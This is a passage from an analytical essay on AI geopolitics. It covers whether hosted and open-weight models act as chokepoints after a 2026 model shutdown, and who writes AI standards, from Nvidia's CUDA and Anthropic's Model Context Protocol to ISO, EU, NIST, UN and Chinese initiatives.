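| Main work in moving | Adjusting prompts, repeating tests and approvals | Copying the file and changing the connection | Finding chips and rewriting software |
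| Likely time | Hours for a stopgap, weeks or months for a full change | Days | Years |

Switching a request from one model to another can be quick. When Anthropic's filter blocks a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers the user instead. Checking that a new model behaves acceptably on a company's own tasks takes longer. If a business has built a product around how one model behaves, its instructions may work badly with another.

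A hosted model can therefore be lost suddenly, but the loss is fairly easy to repair. Losing access to chips would take effect slowly and be very hard to repair, and open-weight models don't protect a user against it as they do against losing a hosted model. Someone who has DeepSeek's weights but cannot buy chips can keep answering as many questions as today, but no more, until the equipment wears out or becomes too slow to be worth its electricity.

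This makes the shutdown less important than it might seem. The buyer's outside option for models (*y* in the bargaining example) is already fairly high, and a government can raise it cheaply by requiring its agencies to keep an open-weight model ready. The outside option for chips is still low, and raising it requires building factories.

### Are weights a chokepoint?

Hosted American models come closer to meeting Fishman's first condition for a chokepoint, a dominant share, than his others. Three American companies make the strongest publicly available models. But they compete with each other, so Washington would have to restrict all three to block access to these models, and in June it left comparable models unrestricted.

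Whether a substitute exists depends on the task. For most office work and programming, a model that is some months behind is good enough and usually cheaper. For finding unknown flaws in complicated software, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. A defender using last year's model against an attacker with this year's is at a serious disadvantage, a point Christakis makes against European commentators who said they were better off without such models. The American position is therefore strongest in cybersecurity, and perhaps in research, and much weaker in the ordinary uses that most customers have.

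The June shutdown did a lot of harm at home. Anthropic lost its newest product in every market, and American companies and researchers lost access to it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concludes that American developers can now see their flagship products suspended with little warning. The harm could be smaller next time. While the models were off, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to let it collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes it did to comply with the directive. A company that knows which users are foreign can cut them off and keep its American customers, so carrying out the threat would do less harm at home and the threat would be more believable.

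Released weights cannot be a chokepoint, because nobody can close access to a file that thousands of people already have. A government can still stop the next release. Closed American models are a possible chokepoint only while others cannot match them, and open-weight models from China are a large part of what limits that chokepoint.

For that reason, some Americans might want to ban the open release of powerful models. There are also safety arguments for a ban, because a developer cannot withdraw a dangerous model after publishing it. The French AI and Digital Council mentions a bill before Congress that could restrict the sharing of weights. The effects of a ban would depend on who imposed it and whom it applied to.

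If the United States stopped only its own developers from releasing open weights, users who want them would turn even more to Chinese models. If it also forbade American cloud companies to host Chinese models, Amazon and the American inference providers would have to drop them, but providers elsewhere could keep running the copies they have. Washington could try to use its control of compute to restrict those providers too, by attaching a condition to their chips, as it did in November over Chinese tenants. It would then be asking buyers in the Gulf and Southeast Asia to give up cheap models they like, soon after inviting them to buy American systems.

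A Chinese decision to stop publishing model weights would matter most. If Beijing or the Chinese companies made that decision, perhaps because the models had become too valuable or too dangerous to give away, everyone else could keep using the last version released, and for a few months hardly anyone would notice. After two years that version might be badly out of date, and countries without a strong developer of their own would have to choose between hosted access from American or Chinese companies. Their protection against a repeat of June 2026 currently depends on a few Chinese laboratories continuing to publish weights.

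## Where AI standards are written, 2017 to 2026

The American government can decide who buys the best chips and, at times, who may use a model. These powers do not settle how AI systems connect to one another, what checks developers should make, or what governments may forbid. Company engineers mostly decide how systems connect, and American companies have largely got their way there. Committees of experts write the checks, and American companies have had mixed results with them. Diplomats argue over what governments may forbid, and the American government has mostly tried to stop others from writing any political rules.

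### Nvidia's closed interfaces

CUDA, which Nvidia released in 2007, is the software programmers use to run code on Nvidia's chips, and it runs only on Nvidia hardware. Most AI engineers now work in tools such as PyTorch and seldom write CUDA code themselves, but those tools use libraries that Nvidia has tuned for years. Nvidia says in its developer material that there are hundreds of them. A company that switches to other chips has to find or write replacements for the libraries it uses, then check that its models still behave the same.

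Open alternatives to CUDA have existed since December 2008, when an industry group called Khronos published OpenCL, a language meant for any maker's chips. AMD publishes the source code of its own equivalent, ROCm, and Huawei said in 2025 that it would open up its software too, but CUDA has kept its lead. Nvidia's licence also forbids customers to reverse-engineer what its tools produce in order to run it on other chips. Marconi wanted roughly this kind of control over ship radio, but no conference of governments has tried to open CUDA. The largest buyers can avoid CUDA, as Google does by training its Gemini models on its own chips, but a university or a small company usually can't.

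Chips that work together on one model have to exchange data constantly, and Nvidia connects its chips with NVLink. Nvidia's competitors, including AMD, Intel and Cisco, founded the UALink consortium in May 2024 to write an open alternative. ABI Research reports that they published a first specification a year later and expected commercial products at the end of 2026. According to Counterpoint Research, the aim was to let companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build cheaper systems from standard parts.

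Nvidia answered with NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies connect their own chips to NVLink through a small bridge chip that Nvidia supplies. The customer's side of the bridge uses an open standard, UCIe, but the connection beyond the bridge still belongs to Nvidia. Amazon, one of the companies that UALink was supposed to help, is using NVLink Fusion for its Trainium4 chips. Nvidia announced in 2026 that Amazon's chip designers will also be the first to work with it on custom memory for the same system.

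NVLink, which already worked, has so far beaten UALink, which a committee was still writing, much as TCP/IP won among internet protocols. But TCP/IP was free to copy and NVLink is not, so buyers may care more about whether a product works than whether it is open. It is too early to judge UALink, though, because its first products were due only about now.

CUDA and NVLink are the best evidence in AI for the White House claim. Nvidia, the dominant owner, chose the specifications, and many users who would prefer open ones use Nvidia's anyway. But the control belongs to Nvidia, and the American government has no more say over the design of NVLink than Britain had over the Eastern company's codebooks. The contest between NVLink and UALink is also weak evidence about national power, since most of the companies on both sides are American.

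### Why Anthropic gave its protocol away

In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared way to connect AI applications to outside data and tools, such as a company's calendar or customer database. Before that, each application needed its own connector for each tool, so developers might have to write *m* × *n* connectors for *m* applications and *n* tools. With a shared protocol they write about *m* + *n* pieces of software, one for each application and one for each tool.

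SD Times names six products that use MCP, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, and counts over 10,000 MCP servers, the small programs that offer a tool. Linking each server to each product separately would take about 60,000 connectors, compared with about 10,006 programs under the protocol, one for each server and product. Without MCP, developers would have written connectors for only the one or two most popular products.

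In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation (2025), part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that looks after shared software. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for giving instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose. In June of that year, Google had given the Linux Foundation its protocol for communication between agents.

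Anthropic gave up very little by moving MCP to a neutral home. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were already using it, and any of them could have switched to a protocol of its own if Anthropic had changed the rules to favour Claude. Charging for MCP or shutting out a rival would probably have caused the same split. Anthropic earns its money from Claude, and every new tool that works with MCP makes Claude more useful, although it also makes ChatGPT more useful. The move also reassured companies that were hesitant to build on a protocol owned by a competitor.

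The founders kept some influence. Eight American companies each paid $350,000 for the top level of membership: Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The fee secures "influence over the strategic direction, budget, and approval of new technical projects", according to a description quoted by The Stack. In 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation announced 97 more members and a new chair of its governing board, David Nalley, who works for Amazon. The engineers who maintain each project still make the technical decisions, so the fee does not buy control of the protocol.

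Companies tend to give an interface away when it makes their main product more useful, and to keep it proprietary when it stops customers from leaving. Nvidia has an incentive to keep CUDA proprietary because it keeps people from buying other companies' chips. As with TCP/IP, nobody can now refuse MCP to anyone, so Chinese developers can use it on the same terms as American ones.

The world may not stay on one set of protocols. At a July 2026 meeting of officials, company staff and researchers, speakers thought that the United States and China might split over standards for AI agents (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

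### The ISO and IEC committee

ISO and IEC set up their joint committee on AI, SC 42, in 2017. An American organisation, ANSI, runs its secretariat. The committee first met in Beijing, and its first chair, Wael Diab, worked for Huawei at the time. The United States and China have one vote each, so neither can pass a standard alone.

The committee's best-known product is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It describes a management system, meaning the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and the effects on people, keep records, and correct what goes wrong. An outside auditor can certify the organisation. The standard doesn't limit a model's capabilities or set a minimum score for models, so a certificate is only weak evidence that a particular model is safe.

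Large American companies had little reason to resist such a standard because they already employ people to write policies and prepare for audits. By early 2025, both Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic had certificates. It is hard to tell whether large American companies shaped the text or merely found it easy to accept. Büthe and Mattli's survey of companies in standards committees took place long before SC 42 existed, and the counts of Chinese and American posts in ISO do not separate out AI.

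### The European standards for the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess credit. The act states those duties broadly and leaves the detail to CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC.

The European Commission says it checks whether a finished standard matches the EU's AI Act and, if it does, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", so authorities start by assuming it meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to show that it meets the law.

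The standards came late, which the standards expert Adam Leon Smith blamed on their complexity, the standards bodies' limited resources, and the need for agreement in one of the largest and most varied committees Europe has had. He added that the act contains requirements that no existing international work covered, so adopting ISO's texts would not have solved the problem. Critics also objected to how the committee worked. A complaint to the European Ombudsman followed an exchange with the Commission about how open the process was and what kinds of expert took part.

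In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that if the public comment stage on a delayed standard went well, they would skip the formal vote and deal with the comments in the next version. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) called the measure exceptional and temporary.

The first standard, EN 18286, appeared in July 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of quality management system requirements for any organisation that provides AI systems. It came into force as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to the tracker Digital Policy Alert. In *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, Smith called it "home-grown" and noted that it had reached the comment stage before a draft that CEN and CENELEC were preparing jointly with ISO and IEC.

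EN 18286 is similar enough to ISO/IEC 42001 that the European draft includes an annex matching the two, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*. A company with an ISO certificate can probably reuse much of its paperwork, but the certificate does not replace the European standard. Europe thus accepted the international text as a reference but kept control of the legal test.

The EU has postponed duties that the standards were meant to support. An amending regulation of July 2026 moved the start date of the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The AI Act's transparency rules still took effect on 2 August.

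### NIST and the American tests

In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework that Congress had asked for. The framework groups a company's work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. Companies may follow as much of it as they like, and nobody certifies them. NIST has also worked with Singapore and Japan on tables that match their guidelines to its own. This influence depends on other governments finding the text useful, since they can buy chips without accepting it.

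| | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 | NIST framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads the work | A joint ISO and IEC committee with an American secretariat | CEN and CENELEC | NIST |
| Who asked for it | National members of ISO and IEC | The European Commission | The US Congress |
| Who uses it | Companies that want a certificate | Providers of high-risk systems for the EU market | Companies that choose to |
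| What it covers | How an organisation manages AI | How a provider meets the AI Act | How an organisation thinks about risk |

A shared method for measuring what a model can do, such as whether it can help somebody build a weapon, would matter more than any of these. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI since May 2026, to test their models before release. These five companies make most of the leading American models, so CAISI's methods had a good chance of becoming de facto standards.

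The executive order of June 2026 made that less likely. As Tanner and colleagues explain, it put the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge of early access to powerful models, and gave NIST only a consulting role. The process for deciding which models the order covers is classified, so other countries cannot read or adopt it. Tanner and colleagues find it unclear whether the new arrangement will connect to CAISI's testing.

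Galante and Feldman complained in 2025 that NIST's mandate was too narrowly technical and took too little account of foreign policy. They pointed out that a company can call its model safe and nobody has an authoritative way to check. In September 2026 the heads of two American laboratories asked for such a method at the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted systems that would let states evaluate and verify models, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

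### The UN panel and dialogue

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied at the same meeting that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). In February he had told a summit in New Delhi that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

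*What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes an American preference for de facto standards, which the export programme is meant to spread. So the companies that own much of the infrastructure want agreed tests, while their government is wary of the forums where countries might agree on them. The companies may have mixed motives, since a common test would also bind their competitors.

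The UN went ahead with two new bodies. One, the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, presented its first report in July 2026. The report found that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 percent. The panel's co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

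The second body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July with all 193 member states. Its mandate is to discuss cooperation and share good practice (United Nations, 2026), so it cannot adopt rules. It will meet once more, in New York in May 2027, and has no mandate after that. The United States sent a senior adviser, and the heads of the leading American laboratories did not attend the neighbouring ITU summit, according to Semafor.

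The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions before the dialogue. Governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. If that ranking is a fair guide, many governments care more about getting the technology and the skills to use it than about who writes the rules.

The United States can stay out of any AI treaty, as it stayed out of the Dubai telecommunications treaty in 2012. But it does make rules with China, the one country whose refusal to join would matter as much. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the two on AI incidents, which they can reach without the other 191 countries.

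### China's world AI organisation

China takes the opposite position in public. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within a UN framework. In July 2025 China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan, which promised to help developing countries gain access to AI and supported work on standards through the ITU, ISO and IEC. At the same time, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai.

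Representatives of 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the launch and called WAICO a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). China was the first to approve the agreement, by a vote of its legislature on 6 November (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

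Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) counts all of WAICO's original members as countries of the Global South, including Brazil, Indonesia, South Africa and, less obviously, Russia. It argues that Beijing's bid to lead would lack traction if Chinese models were not popular. China has also offered some 5,000 training places through regional groups. China and the United States are both trying to spread expertise through training. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, describes young people in Burkina Faso learning AI skills in an American-funded centre, while trainees from Indonesia and Laos study industrial automation and the Chinese view of AI in Suzhou.

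Participants in the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues summarise called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, noting that it had no Western members, few African ones and few high-ranking signatories. They thought China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing models than by diplomacy. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* quotes Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, who suspects that China's calls for openness are partly a way to get foreign chips, talent and research that it still needs.

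The sceptics are probably right about WAICO as it stands. It has hardly begun work, and signing its founding agreement commits nobody to a standard. But several of them said much the same about Pax Silica, which had 24 signatories after its June 2026 summit. Participants questioned what it offers without a public plan. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and became a founding member of WAICO in July, so it evidently doesn't think it has chosen either group's rules.

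### Whether Chinese models carry Chinese rules

In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) make the more serious argument that the spread of cheap open-weight models from China risks entrenching Chinese standards. They say Beijing combines broad guidelines that reflect the Communist Party's concerns with specific technical rules on what data developers may use for training, what models may say, and what registration and review services must go through. If other countries adopt similar rules, Chinese companies will already comply and American ones will have to pay to adapt.

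A safety benchmark from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think tank, includes a category for "sensitive politics", which covers territorial sovereignty and historical questions. A ministry in another country that used this benchmark to choose a model would be adopting its political judgements as well as its technical tests.

A country can use Chinese AI models without adopting China's AI rules. Someone who downloads a Chinese model may find that it tends to avoid certain subjects, which DeepSeek users notice at once, as a critical article in Lawfare points out. But they would have to register with a regulator only if their own government passed a law requiring it. Wong and Fedasiuk's case would be much stronger if they could name a country that had passed such a law because of the models.

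Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, suggests a commercial route in which China gives the weights away, sells the equipment and services around them, and gains customers who depend on it, as Huawei did with telephone networks. This account fits places that buy Chinese cloud services, but fits badly where American companies host the Chinese models on Nvidia chips, as many now do. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, also expect wide adoption to affect governance, but advise policymakers to find out first how people use the models.

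China seems more likely to set a de facto standard through tests than through model weights. In Geneva in July 2026, the academy behind the benchmark launched an international initiative to pool methods for evaluating AI models and invited organisations from around the world to join. China would have such a standard if many countries without their own testing institutes used the initiative's methods, in a field where the United States has classified part of its own process. It is not yet clear how many organisations will join or whether the shared methods will include the political category.

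Wong and Fedasiuk accept that China's engagement may have been "more performative than substantive", but argue that it still earns goodwill. They want the United States to take part in multilateral talks and shape them. That seems sound advice even if they overrate the danger, because participants have most influence during drafting, and a government that stays away can only refuse the result.

China could also weaken its own position by stopping foreigners from downloading its companies' model weights. Chatham House cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies have discussed the possibility with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu.

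### The European Union as a counterexample

The EU has little computing power, since its members share the remaining tenth of the largest machines with Britain, Japan, India, the Gulf and everyone else. American companies still follow EU rules because the AI Act applies to any company that places an AI system on the European market, wherever the company is based (Cooley).

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is the best test so far of whether foreign companies will accept its AI rules. The European Commission published the code in July 2025 as one way for developers of large models to show that they comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, although the act still binds both companies. Some signatories had lobbied against parts of the act, so they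 accepted rules they would not have chosen. A developer that breaks the act's rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover.

The EU's power over its own market does not automatically extend to other countries. The law professor Anu Bradford named the wider influence of EU rules the Brussels effect, and argued that it depends on companies finding it cheaper to run one product worldwide than a separate one for Europe. That happened in 2018, when most domain-name registrars responded to EU privacy rules by hiding customers' details everywhere. The effect is less certain with AI, because a company can switch a hosted feature on in one country and off in another. In 2024 Meta kept a version of its Llama model out of the EU and Apple delayed some AI features there, both citing European rules. Safety work is harder to divide by country, because if a developer has to test a model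 for dangerous abilities before selling it in the EU, the results also apply to the same model elsewhere.

South Korea offers better evidence than Britain of the EU's reach beyond its borders. Britain's national standards body, BSI, published EN 18286 in July 2026 (BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026), but it belongs to the European standards organisations, which expect their members to publish every European standard. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" systems much as the EU does on high-risk ones, though Korean legislators had their own reasons.

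The postponement of the high-risk rules counts somewhat against the EU. American officials had criticised the act, but dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had also asked for a pause, and the supporting standards were not ready. The EU could probably have kept to its timetable if it had written the standards sooner. Domestic companies had as much to do with the retreat as any foreign power, as with the British cable rates in 1879.

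The EU needs American supplies. It joined Pax Silica in June 2026, a few days after the shutdown of Fable 5, when many of the group's members wanted reassurance about access to American models. The EU has not so far had to repeal its AI Act as a result. But its leverage over a foreign developer depends on how much that developer values selling in Europe. The Commission can fine a company for how it sells a model there but cannot make it offer the model.
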